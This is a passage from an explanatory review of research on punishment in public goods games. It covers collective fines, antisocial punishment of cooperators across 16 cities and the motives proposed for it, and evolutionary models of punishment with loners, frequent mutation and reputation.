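Committed collective punishment raised earnings less clearly than it raised contributions. In the last ten rounds, these groups earned 3.2 tokens more than groups without punishment, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Over all 50 rounds they earned slightly less, 38.8 tokens compared with 40.0, because they lost many tokens through early failures.

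Groups contributed 81 percent of the time when the penalty was in force and 43 percent when it was not. Part of this gap exists because cooperative groups were more likely to vote for the penalty. Because the person whose vote counted was chosen at random, it is fairer to compare rounds with the same number of votes in favour.

| Members in favour | Contributed with penalty | Contributed without | Earnings with penalty | Earnings without |
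|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |

The penalty clearly raised contributions when two or three members wanted it. When only one did, the rise was not significant and average earnings were lower. None of the three differences in earnings was significant at the 5 percent level, but the pattern fits the theory that, under the penalty, a selfish player should contribute only if there is a better than even chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 79 percent likely to contribute.

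The vote itself may also have helped. In a 1997 experiment, Nalbantian and Schotter imposed a similar scheme, which paid a high wage if the group met a target and a low wage otherwise. According to Mengel and colleagues, effort rose at first but ended no higher than without the scheme. They suggest that people coordinate better on a penalty they have chosen, perhaps because choosing it signals that they intend to contribute. This remains a guess because the two experiments differ in other ways.

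### Policing one another or resisting together

A collective fine also gives group members a reason to control each other. In the five-player game, a defector costs each of the other four 6 tokens in lost returns. If the authority also fines everyone 20 tokens, each loses 26, which gives them over four times as much reason to stop the defector. Authorities sometimes rely on this because neighbours and colleagues know things that an inspector cannot find out.

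The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn analysed this indirect form of control in a series of papers from the late 1980s. A group under collective sanctions may police its own members or unite against the authority, for example by hiding evidence or refusing to cooperate with inspectors. Every member, including the defector, gains 20 if the group blocks the fine, whereas policing sets four members against one. Resistance is even more attractive when the authority's demands do not benefit the group. For example, prisoners who are punished together when one man escapes gain nothing from preventing escapes except avoiding the punishment.

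Policing also requires members to have some influence over the offender. *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (Schild, 2026) gives the example of a football authority that bans all of a team's supporters from the next match because a handful lit flares. Most supporters probably never met the culprits and could not have stopped them.

In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) tested whether collective fines strengthen policing among group members. Students at Columbia University played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each player could contribute up to 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid every member half a token. A computer checked each group with a probability of one third. Under individual sanctions, it took 7 tokens from anyone who had contributed 10 or less. Under collective sanctions, it took 7 tokens from all three members if any of them had contributed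 10 or less. In half the conditions, players could then pay 1 token to take 2 from another member.

| | Individual fines | Collective fines |
|---|---|---|
| No peer punishment | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Peer punishment | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Letting participants punish each other raised average contributions under both kinds of fine, but less under collective fines, the reverse of what the policing argument predicts. Most participants called the collective rule unfair, and Chapkovski thinks this explains the result.

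The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence, because the fines were too small to deter a selfish player under either rule. Contributing the required 11 tokens instead of nothing cost a player 5.5, while the expected fine was 2.3. The difference between 11.35 and 10.03 is also less certain than its p-value of 0.01 suggests, because it comes from ten groups under individual fines and nine under collective fines, and choices within a group influence one another. The overall effect of collective fines is not significant in a regression that covers all four conditions and allows for repeated choices by the same player.

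An earlier experiment by Eric Dickson, reported in an unpublished 2007 paper, is the usual evidence that collective punishment can backfire. As Chapkovski describes it, one member of each group of five acted as an authority who could punish the other four only as a group. Collective punishment had a small, short-lived positive effect when the authority earned more if the others contributed, but a negative effect when the authority's interests were opposed to the group's. This fits Heckathorn's point that people's response to a collective sanction may depend on whose interests it serves.

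Mengel and colleagues object that Dickson's experiment had no comparable condition without collective punishment, so it cannot show whether such punishment helps. They add that the maximum penalty was far too small to stop a selfish player from free-riding, and that members had to pay three times the usual price to punish each other. Dickson's results are therefore better evidence about authorities' motives than about collective punishment itself.

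*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) gives the common explanation for failures of collective sanctions, which is that they are widely seen as unfair and likely to crowd out people's own motivation to comply. But in a 2010 experiment by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda, a team whose average contribution was too low had one random member excluded from the shared earnings. Participants found this unfair, yet cooperation rose significantly. Chapkovski points out that the risk of exclusion grew with the number of members who contributed too little, so each player could reduce their own risk by contributing.

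### Fining the people who enforce cooperation

An authority may also punish only some cooperators. For example, officials may treat people who punish defectors as vigilantes and fine them along with the defectors. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, August 2026) compares such policies in a model. Players on a 100-by-100 grid play a two-player game with each of their four neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

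Besides plain cooperators and defectors, there are two kinds of enforcer, both of whom always cooperate. Punishers give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, and rewarders give up the same amount to increase a cooperator's. An institution takes 1 point per interaction from the types it targets. When it targets either kind of enforcer, it penalizes people who contributed and also helped to sustain cooperation.

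Fining only defectors produced the most cooperation. Fining defectors along with punishers, rewarders or both produced less, but still more than having no institution. No policy that fined punishers or rewarders but spared defectors raised cooperation, and fining punishers, either alone or with rewarders, nearly eliminated it. When defectors were already fined, fining rewarders too made little difference, while fining punishers too clearly reduced cooperation.

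This is because fining defectors and punishers equally leaves the difference between their payoffs unchanged but gives plain cooperators, the second-order free-riders of this model, an advantage over punishers. None of the policies fined plain cooperators. If the institution fined all four types equally, every payoff would fall by the same amount, so the fine would not affect which type spreads, like the fixed fine in the five-player game.

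Even the best policy helped only when peer enforcement was strong. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with a fee of 0.6, cooperation disappeared under every policy when enforcers changed a neighbour's payoff by 0.4 or 1. When they changed it by 3, fining defectors slowed the decline, but the share of cooperators still fell to less than a third of its original level by the end. The institution's fine of 1 was small compared with what a defector gained, so these simulations do not show what a larger fine on defectors would achieve.

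## How often people punish cooperators, and why

Mistaken fines and group penalties hurt cooperators whom nobody meant to single out. But some players punish contributors even when they see every contribution accurately and choose each target themselves. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) that how often this happens depends heavily on where the experiment takes place.

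### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. The students played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The stakes were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, so a player who kept all 20 tokens earned 12 more than by contributing them all. In the punishment rounds, a player could spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of the others, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

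Punishment counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the antisocial share of all punishment ranged from 6 percent in Melbourne to 48 percent in Muscat. The cities differed much less in how they punished free-riders.

In Boston, students spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing each player who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. If three full contributors each punished a complete free-rider this much, the free-rider would lose about 25 tokens, twice the gain from free-riding. In some other cities, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as they punished free-riders. The hit rate and the false-positive rate are then about equal, and punishment gives nobody a reason to contribute.

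| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
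| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment did not significantly change contributions. The average hardly rose in Dnipropetrovsk and fell slightly in Muscat, Riyadh and Athens. Students in the last three cities also lost tokens to fines and fees, so they earned less with punishment than without it.

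Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, and those in Melbourne contributed the least. The large differences appeared only when students could punish. Contributions in the punishment rounds were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities.

The correlation between antisocial punishment and low contributions does not show which caused the other. Students in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment already contributed less in the first punishment round, before anyone had received a fine. They may have expected others to punish cooperators, or people who dislike contributing may also be more willing to punish people who contribute.

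There is some evidence that people expect antisocial punishment. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of the motives for such punishment, describes an experiment in which Gächter and Herrmann had Swiss and Russian participants play a single round. Participants in both countries accurately predicted the local level of antisocial punishment. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Russia, mostly because the most generous Russians gave less.

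Where antisocial punishment was common, free-riders who were fined also raised their next contribution by less, or not at all. They had less to gain by changing, since a higher contribution would not protect them. Sylwester and colleagues point out that in 12 of the 16 cities, students who received antisocial punishment did not contribute significantly less afterwards. Most of the damage may therefore come from weaker pressure on free-riders and the expectation of punishment, rather than from cooperators who give up after a fine.

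### Norms and institutions

Herrmann and colleagues compared students' behaviour with the strength of civic norms and the rule of law in the countries where they lived. The measure of civic norms came from a survey that asked people how justifiable they found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. The rule of law was measured by an index that covers courts, police, contract enforcement and crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries that scored low on either measure, and each relationship remained significant when the analysis included both. Stronger civic norms also went with harsher punishment of free-riders, but a stronger rule of law did not.

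One possible reason is that people who trust the courts see less need for private revenge, and people who condemn fare-dodging see no reason to punish someone who paid. But the 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, and all the groups in a country share the same scores. The statistical tests treat each group of four as a separate observation, so they probably overstate how certain the relationships are.

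Many other national characteristics also correlate with antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues list income per head, democracy, individualism and acceptance of unequal power, all of which are related to one another. The economist Herbert Gintis stressed democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points to China as an exception, with few political freedoms and little antisocial punishment. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, ask whether the influence might also run the other way, with a readiness to punish cooperators weakening the rule of law.

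### Who punishes whom

A player can be an antisocial punisher under the 2008 definition without punishing anyone generous. For example, a player might contribute nothing and fine another who also contributes nothing, or give 2 tokens and fine someone who gives 3 while the rest of the group gives 15. Bryson and colleagues found cases in the same data where the lowest contributor punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that player give more.

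Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data using the target's absolute contribution. Players who contributed more received less punishment, and received it less often. For each extra token a player contributed, punishment usually fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 tokens. The relationship was significant in every city except Riyadh and Muscat, and contributing more did not bring more punishment in any city.

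Players who contributed nothing punished cooperators, but they punished other defectors more often. Full contributors were the most likely to punish defectors. Players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than players who gave 10 to 19 were. In many cities, contributors were not significantly more likely than defectors to punish at all, which is further evidence against models in which only cooperators punish.

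The two analyses are compatible, because cooperators can receive less punishment than free-riders and still receive enough to weaken the incentive to contribute. The result is also not due to the definition alone. Andrews cites a 2018 reanalysis by Fu and Putterman that reached similar conclusions when counting only punishment of players who had given more than their group's average.

### Revenge for earlier fines

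Herrmann and colleagues tested revenge more directly than any other motive. Students who had lost more to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two, and not significant in the other seven. Students did not know who had fined them, so any revenge was what Fehr and Gächter call blind revenge.

Part of this pattern may come from quarrelsome groups, whose members both impose and receive many fines. Revenge also cannot explain the antisocial punishment that Bryson and colleagues found in the first round of the same data, or the antisocial punishment in the single-round games in Switzerland and Russia. Some free-riders may instead punish pre-emptively, as Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire suggested. Experiments that reveal who punished whom are a stronger test of the revenge explanation.

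### Getting ahead of the others

Punishment can also improve a player's relative position. In the 16 cities, a punisher who spent 1 token took 3 from the target, so the difference between their earnings shifted by 2 tokens in the punisher's favor. If punishers lose as much as their targets, the difference stays the same, so a player who punishes only to get ahead should stop.

In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 22 percent of spending on punishment was antisocial when fines were much larger than fees, and none was when the two were equal, according to Kuběna and colleagues. A larger experiment by Egas and Riedl, which recruited Dutch speakers around the world, found a weaker response to the price of punishing. Sylwester and colleagues report that 28 percent of all punishments in that experiment were antisocial when punishing was cheap and about 20 percent when fee and fine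 were equal. The share was still 13 percent when punishers lost three times as much as their targets. In American data, Carpenter found that free-riders who punished cooperators did not respond to the price at all.

Relative position is therefore part of the explanation, but some people will punish a cooperator even if doing so leaves them further behind. Masclet and colleagues let players express disapproval with points that took no money from anyone. Players gave these points to low contributors but not to high ones. If antisocial punishers mainly wanted to send a message such as "give more", they could have used the points. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce the other player's earnings, and suggest that the underlying motive is status. Nobody can gain status in an anonymous laboratory, so this explanation depends on habits people bring from outside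 and on evolutionary models.

In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) paid players only for their final rank in their group, with 5,000 forints for first place, 3,000 for second, 2,000 for third and 1,000 for last. The 80 Hungarian students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four and received 1,000 points per round. The experimenters doubled the common pot before sharing it. From the sixth round on, a player could take up to 500 points from each of the others, at a cost of a quarter of the points taken. Everyone could see how many points the others had accumulated.

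Under these rules, each point contributed left the contributor half a point poorer and each rival half a point richer. Contributions fell during the first five rounds, and punishment did not bring them back up. Players' contributions did not predict how much they punished or were punished. Players who had earned less than the rest of their group punished more, significantly so in the last two rounds. Players did not punish more after being punished more in the previous round, so there was no sign of revenge.

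This pattern fits competition, but the evidence is limited. Players who punished a lot in earlier rounds had paid for it, so they may have been poor because they punished, rather than punishing because they were poor. That would also help explain why the link appeared only late in the game. If players were punishing to reduce the leader's earnings, richer players should have received more punishment overall, but they did not receive significantly more. The experiment also had only 20 groups and no comparison group whose members kept their own earnings. Because the total prize money was fixed, cooperation could not benefit the group, so the students had no cooperative norm worth enforcing.

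### Resentment of generous players

People may punish a very generous player for making them look stingy. Herrmann and colleagues mention "do-gooder derogation", the psychologists' term for disparaging people whose good behaviour reflects badly on oneself. If this is the motive, the most generous member of a group should be punished more than someone who is merely above average. That is hard to test in groups of four, where a member who gives more than average is often also the most generous.

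Kuběna and colleagues studied 118 participants, mostly science students in Prague, in groups of twelve. They played six rounds with punishment and six without. Participants received 20 Czech crowns per round, and the experimenters doubled the common pot. As in Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's income. Players could not track one another between rounds.

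Overall, punishment fell as contributions rose, but it increased again among the most generous quarter. The highest contributors received 0.31 points of punishment on average, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. In the 30 cases where the top contribution was far above the rest, the average was 0.47. This increase appeared in eight of the ten groups.

Twenty-five players regularly or occasionally punished someone who contributed more than the median while sparing or favouring a lower contributor, and 15 of them punished the highest contributor at least once. They tended to contribute little themselves. Competition for relative earnings is a poor explanation for their choices, because top contributors had kept the least money and each punishment point took less from them than from a free-rider. Kuběna and colleagues estimate that these punishers paid about one and a half times as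 much as they would have paid to do the same damage to a low contributor.

Kuběna and colleagues favour envy of people who behave differently from oneself as the explanation. But the same players often punished free-riders too and spared those in the middle, which seems more like a dislike of anyone unusual. Blind revenge is also possible, and the researchers did not ask players for their reasons. The effect was small. The additional 0.15 points reduced a top contributor's income for the round by about 1.5 percent, and top contributors still received far less punishment than the average player, who received about 1.6 points.

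People also resent generosity in experiments without fines. Sylwester and colleagues describe an American study in which participants voted to expel both selfish members and those who gave a lot and took little. They also cite bargaining experiments in several small societies where some people rejected offers of more than half the money. The person who rejects such an offer loses more than the person who made it, so competition cannot explain the rejections. The usual explanation is that accepting a large gift creates a debt and puts the recipient in a subordinate position.

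### Confusion

Some players may punish cooperators because they do not understand the game. Bryson and colleagues note that participants must first pass a test on how their own and others' choices affect earnings, but a test cannot stop people from clicking carelessly, and students in some cities may have understood the rules better than in others. If carelessness were the explanation, however, players would presumably also have given disapproval points to high contributors in the experiment by Masclet and colleagues. Confusion more plausibly explains the punishment that remains when the punisher loses three times as much as the target.

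None of these motives accounts for all the evidence. Revenge is common but cannot explain the first punishment, and competition explains punishment better when it costs the punisher little. Resentment best explains why players single out the most generous member, but the direct evidence for it is mainly one small effect found in Prague.

### What punishment costs in 360 settings

The experiments above each changed only a few features of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features at once, in 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. Other features included the return on contributions, the price of punishment, and whether players could chat or reward one another. The researchers ran each combination with and without punishment.

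Alsobay and colleagues compared such different games by their normalized efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards.

| | Contributions without punishment | With punishment | Efficiency without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

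Punishment raised contributions but lowered efficiency in both waves, though the drop in the second wave just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). If players neither punished nor rewarded, efficiency would equal the share of the endowment they contributed. In the first wave, efficiency was 0.17 below that share with punishment and 0.02 below it without. Fines and fees therefore used up roughly 15 percent of the possible gains from cooperation.

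In the first wave, punishment's effect on efficiency ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. Each condition ran only once, so the researchers pooled similar conditions into 20 clusters. In the second wave, with 8 to 12 groups per condition, the effect ranged from a 29 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences rather than chance, so the extremes probably exaggerate how much the setting matters.

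They then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how efficient groups in the second wave would be with punishment, given how efficient they were without it. The model accounted for about half of the variation. None of the 553 people who attempted the same task, including 53 academics, did better than the model.

| Feature | Predicted efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|
| Players can chat | Higher |
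| Players can reward one another | Higher |
| Higher return on contributions | Slightly higher |
| More rounds | Higher only if players can chat |
| Money starts in the common pot, and players may withdraw any amount | Higher |
| Money starts in the common pot, and players must withdraw all or nothing | Lower |

Chat was by far the most important factor in the model's predictions. Shuffling the information about chat raised the model's error by 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for shuffling whether the money started in the common pot. Longer games with chat were less beneficial when players could see what others had earned.

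The size of a fine relative to the fee for imposing it hardly improved the model's predictions. That is surprising, because doubling the effect of punishment raised earnings considerably in the Sydney experiment with faulty records. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the size of the fine, or that their model failed to capture how fines work.

The 2025 preprint and its supplement do not analyse punishment by how much the target had contributed. The loss of efficiency is therefore the net effect of all punishment, and the share due to punishing cooperators is unknown. Chat may help players agree on whom to punish, or it may reduce the need to punish anyone. Most participants came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Nottingham, so much of the loss may come from punishing free-riders. The data are public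 and include every contribution and punishment, so other researchers could calculate how much of the loss came from punishing cooperators.

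## Antisocial punishers in well-mixed populations

Punishing a cooperator costs the punisher money and seems to bring no benefit, so it is unclear how the behavior could have spread. Early evolutionary models did not address this question because they excluded such punishment. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) made participation in the public goods game voluntary and showed how cooperators who punish defectors could establish themselves. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) extended that game by letting every type of player punish every other type.

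### A cycle with three stages

In their model, a population of 100 players repeatedly forms random groups of five. Each player contributes c = 1, defects, or stays out as a loner for a fixed payoff σ, which is between the payoff when everyone defects (0) and the payoff when everyone cooperates (r − 1). Only the participants share the pot. If only one member of a group chooses to participate, no game takes place and all five receive σ. Afterwards, each player can punish any of the other four, which lowers the punisher's payoff by γ and the target's by β.

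A strategy combines one of the three actions with separate decisions on whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Earlier models of the voluntary game had only four: cooperators, defectors and loners who never punish, and cooperators who punish defectors.

Without punishment, the population goes through the cycle described earlier, in which defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners. With r = 3 and σ = 1, a lone defector among four cooperators earns 2.4, while cooperators in other groups earn 2. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it earns 1 like them, but two cooperators who meet earn 2 each.

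Punishment can stop this cycle at any of its three stages. The table uses a fine of β = 1 and assumes that everyone else in the newcomer's group punishes newcomers of that type.

| Residents | Newcomers | Newcomer's payoff without punishment | With punishment | Payoff of residents in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | One defector | 2.4 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Defectors | One loner | 1 | −3 | 0 |
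| Loners | Two cooperators in one group | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If only cooperators can punish, the cycle among cooperators, defectors and loners can stop only at cooperation. If everyone can punish, defectors can also use punishment to keep loners out, and loners can use it to keep cooperators out.

None of these stops is permanent. As long as a population of loners contains no cooperators, loners who would punish a cooperator earn the same as loners who would not, so the shares of the two types drift by chance. If the non-punishers take over, cooperators can invade.

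### Averages over 100,000 games

Rand and Nowak calculated how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. They assumed that mutation is so rare that each mutant strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. They averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations of r, σ, γ and β.

| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | All 24 strategies |
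|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Punishment no longer had any benefit once every type could punish. With all 24 strategies, cooperators made up less than half of the population in over 98 percent of the combinations. Players were also worse off than without punishment, probably because defectors, who earn nothing among themselves, partly replaced loners.

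Strategies that punish cooperators made up 40 percent of the population on average, almost the same share as strategies that punish defectors (41 percent) or loners (37 percent). These figures measure readiness to punish, not how much punishment took place. When mutation is rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given time, so a population of loners has no cooperators to punish until a mutant appears.

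Loners made up about four-fifths of those ready to punish cooperators. Cooperators are the main threat to loners, so a population of loners lasts longer if it punishes cooperators, and about 85 percent of loners were ready to do so. Defectors do not need this protection, because a cooperator in a group of defectors already does worse than they do. Only about a quarter of defectors were ready to punish cooperators, and nearly all of those also punished loners, who do threaten defectors. Cooperators who punished other cooperators hardly ever appeared, since they would constantly punish one another.

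Rand and Nowak describe punishment in this model as self-interested, because it protects the punisher's type against competitors. Their payoff formulas only partly support this description. A loner who punishes cooperators never earns more than a loner who doesn't, and earns less when cooperators are present. All loners benefit from the protection, including those who don't punish, so loners have a second-order free-rider problem just as cooperators do. Punishment survives among loners mainly because they seldom have to carry it out.

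In a compulsory game, where nobody can stay out, defectors took over completely. Half of them were ready to punish cooperators and half were not. Chance alone would produce that split, because both kinds of defector earn the same when there are no cooperators to punish. The compulsory game therefore explains neither cooperation nor much actual punishment of cooperators.

### Why cooperation needed weak fines

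Cooperators made up more than 65 percent of the population in a few of the combinations. In these, r was large and the average fine was 0.11, about a tenth of a contribution, compared with 7.45 across all the combinations.

Weak fines help cooperation because they stop defectors from invading cooperators but do not protect loners or defectors from invasion, so the cycle can stop only at cooperation. Suppose r is 4.5, σ is 1 and each fine is 0.11. Without punishment, a lone defector among four cooperators would earn 3.6, slightly more than the 3.5 that cooperators earn in other groups. Four fines reduce this to 3.16, so defectors cannot invade. Cooperators can still invade loners, because two cooperators in a group with three loners earn 3.17 each after the fines, far more than a loner's 1. Loners can still invade defectors, because a loner among defectors keeps 0.56 while the defectors earn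 nothing.

If r is 1.5, a player gains 0.7 by defecting, and four fines of 0.11 no longer deter defection. Consistent with this, Rand and Nowak found that weaker fines favoured cooperation when r was above 4 and harmed it when r was below 2. When fines are severe, all three types can protect themselves, and drift largely determines how long each lasts.

Most of the random combinations had fines several times larger than the contribution, much harsher than in the experiments described so far, so the average of 34 percent mainly reflects severe punishment. However, severe fines do not fully explain the result, because Rand and Nowak obtained very similar results in their main example, where the fine equalled the contribution.

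Rand and Nowak also connect the model to differences between societies. Corruption makes public projects less productive, which lowers r, and violent private enforcement corresponds to a large β. This fits the finding that antisocial punishment is harsher where the rule of law is weak. But students in all 16 cities played with the same r and the same fines, so the explanation works only if, as they assume, the students brought habits from daily life into the laboratory.

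### Do people who stay out punish cooperators?

Rand and Nowak predicted from the model that people who would rather stay out of the game would contribute little when they had to play, and would punish cooperators more than other people did. They tested both predictions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks.

In the first experiment, 73 participants read the rules of a game for groups of four. Each player had 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled all contributions. Participants could play or take a fixed 50 cents, which was more than they would earn if nobody contributed but less than the 80 cents they would earn if everyone contributed everything. About a third stayed out. Everyone then played a compulsory version with new partners. Those who had stayed out contributed about 20 cents on average, and the rest about 30 (p = 0.006).

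The second experiment, with 196 participants, added punishment to the compulsory game. A player could spend 4 cents to take 12 from another, or 8 cents to take 24, and decided in advance how much to punish each possible contribution. A quarter of the participants had stayed out of the voluntary game. They spent an average of about 2.4 cents punishing each player who gave at least as much as they did, while the rest spent about 1.2. The difference remained after Rand and Nowak accounted for how much the punishers had contributed.

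Both results fit the predictions but are only indirect evidence for the model. The model's loners punish cooperators from outside the game, whereas the participants punished after the experimenters had made them play. The most common kind of loner in the model punishes only cooperators, but the participants also punished low contributors about as much as everyone else did. They therefore seem to have been less selective rather than especially hostile to cooperators. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that habits from voluntary games are not the only possible explanation.

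*Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment* (Pancotto, Righi and Takács, 2023) contradicted the second prediction. It reports two experiments with 236 adults in Italian towns, one of which largely repeated Rand and Nowak's design in person. Low contributors did most of the punishing of cooperators. People who preferred to stay out of the game did not significantly punish cooperators or anyone else, and seemed to avoid every kind of involvement. The participants played several versions of the game in succession, so experience may have changed their behaviour. Even so, the evidence that loners are the main punishers of cooperators now rests on a single online experiment.

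### Leaving loners out of punishment

The theoretical result depends heavily on loners taking part in punishment. García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, changed the rules so that loners could neither punish nor be punished. Cooperation then recovered, even though cooperators and defectors could still punish each other and members of their own type.

Loners cannot keep cooperators out without punishing them, and defectors cannot keep loners out without punishing them. Cooperators can still keep defectors out, so the cycle can again stop only at cooperation. Defectors who punish cooperators do little harm, because cooperators rarely invade a population of defectors directly and usually return after loners have replaced the defectors.

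Whether this rule is realistic depends on whether people who stay out can still affect those who take part. A farmer who lives far from a shared irrigation canal probably cannot punish the people who maintain it, but one who lives beside it can damage the gates without joining. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives a political parallel in which part of the public does not defend democratic institutions but penalises people who do. The closest precedent it cites is Rand and Nowak's loner who punishes contributors. García and Traulsen's remedy does not apply in such cases, because outsiders can affect participants.

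### When players often try new strategies

The results so far assume that mutation is rare. But people often experiment, misunderstand or choose at random, and theorists represent this with a high mutation rate. In a 2009 model by Traulsen and colleagues, frequent mutation helped cooperation because it kept producing new punishers, even when punishers did badly. Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, noted that frequent mutation also produces individuals who punish cooperators, a strategy the earlier model had excluded.

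They began with the extreme case in which players choose almost entirely at random, so that all strategies are equally common. A compulsory game has eight strategies, since there are no loners. Half of them punish cooperators and half punish defectors. Each of a player's n − 1 partners therefore punishes that player with probability one half, whether the player contributed or not. For the same reason, each player pays fees for punishing half of their partners on average. If B is what a player receives from other people's contributions, the average payoffs are

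Cooperators: B − Fc − (n − 1)(β + γ)/2

Defectors: B − (n − 1)(β + γ)/2

where F = 1 − r(N − n)/[n(N − 1)]. The term Fc is the gain from free-riding in a population of N players, and in a very large population it equals g. The punishment terms are identical, so they cancel when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Cooperators earn Fc less than defectors, exactly as they would without punishment. In the terms used earlier, the hit rate equals the false-positive rate, so no fine can deter defection.

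With N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, γ = 0.3 and β = c = 1, the average payoffs are as follows:

| Equally common strategies | Cooperators | Defectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0.79 | 1.21 | −0.42 |
| Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | 0.99 | 0.27 | +0.72 |
| All eight strategies | −1.81 | −1.39 | −0.42 |

Punishment by all eight strategies takes 2.6 from everyone and leaves the advantage of defecting unchanged.

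Nobody chooses completely at random, so Hauser and colleagues also simulated lower mutation rates with the same values of N, n, r, γ, β and c. Over a wide range of rates, punishment helped cooperation only if nobody could punish cooperators. Varying how strongly payoffs affected which strategies spread did not change this conclusion.

The simulations also show that García and Traulsen's remedy, exempting loners from punishment, leaves cooperators worse off when mutation is frequent. If all nine strategies in that version of the model are equally common, cooperators and defectors each lose about 2.3 to fines and fees on average, more than the 2 that cooperators earn among themselves, while loners keep their full payoff. Hauser and colleagues do not establish in general how frequent mutation must be before the remedy fails.

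### When players know who punishes

In all of these models, players act before they know anything about their partners, so a punisher cannot attract cooperation through a reputation for punishing defectors. In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) let players learn whether their partners punish defectors and found that cooperation could recover even though players could still punish cooperators.

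In their game, as in the earlier reputation models, a donor can help a recipient at a cost c to give a benefit b, but here the recipient can then punish the donor. Each recipient punishes only donors who refused to help, only donors who helped, all donors or none. With probability λ, the donor knows the recipient's strategy in advance.

Some donors always help and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who help a recipient they know punishes refusals and refuse one they know does not. When they don't know, opportunistic cooperators help and opportunistic defectors refuse. Each player combines one of these four donor rules with one of four recipient rules, which gives 16 strategies.

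Consider a recipient who faces opportunistic defectors and punishes only refusals. With probability λ, the donor knows this and helps, and the recipient gains b. Otherwise the donor refuses, and the recipient pays γ to punish. In a large population, punishing refusals therefore pays if λb > (1 − λ)γ, or

λ > γ/(γ + b)

With b = 4 and γ = 1, donors need to know the recipient's habits only 20 percent of the time. The size of the fine does not appear in the condition, but the fine must exceed c because otherwise donors would have no reason to give in to the threat.

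Recipients who punish helpers gain nothing from their reputation, which mostly deters opportunists who would otherwise have helped them. In Hilbe and Traulsen's simulations, when donors knew nothing about recipients (λ = 0), there was almost no cooperation. Punishment of helpers became fairly common by drift because there were almost no helpers to punish. Above the threshold, recipients quickly came to punish only refusals.

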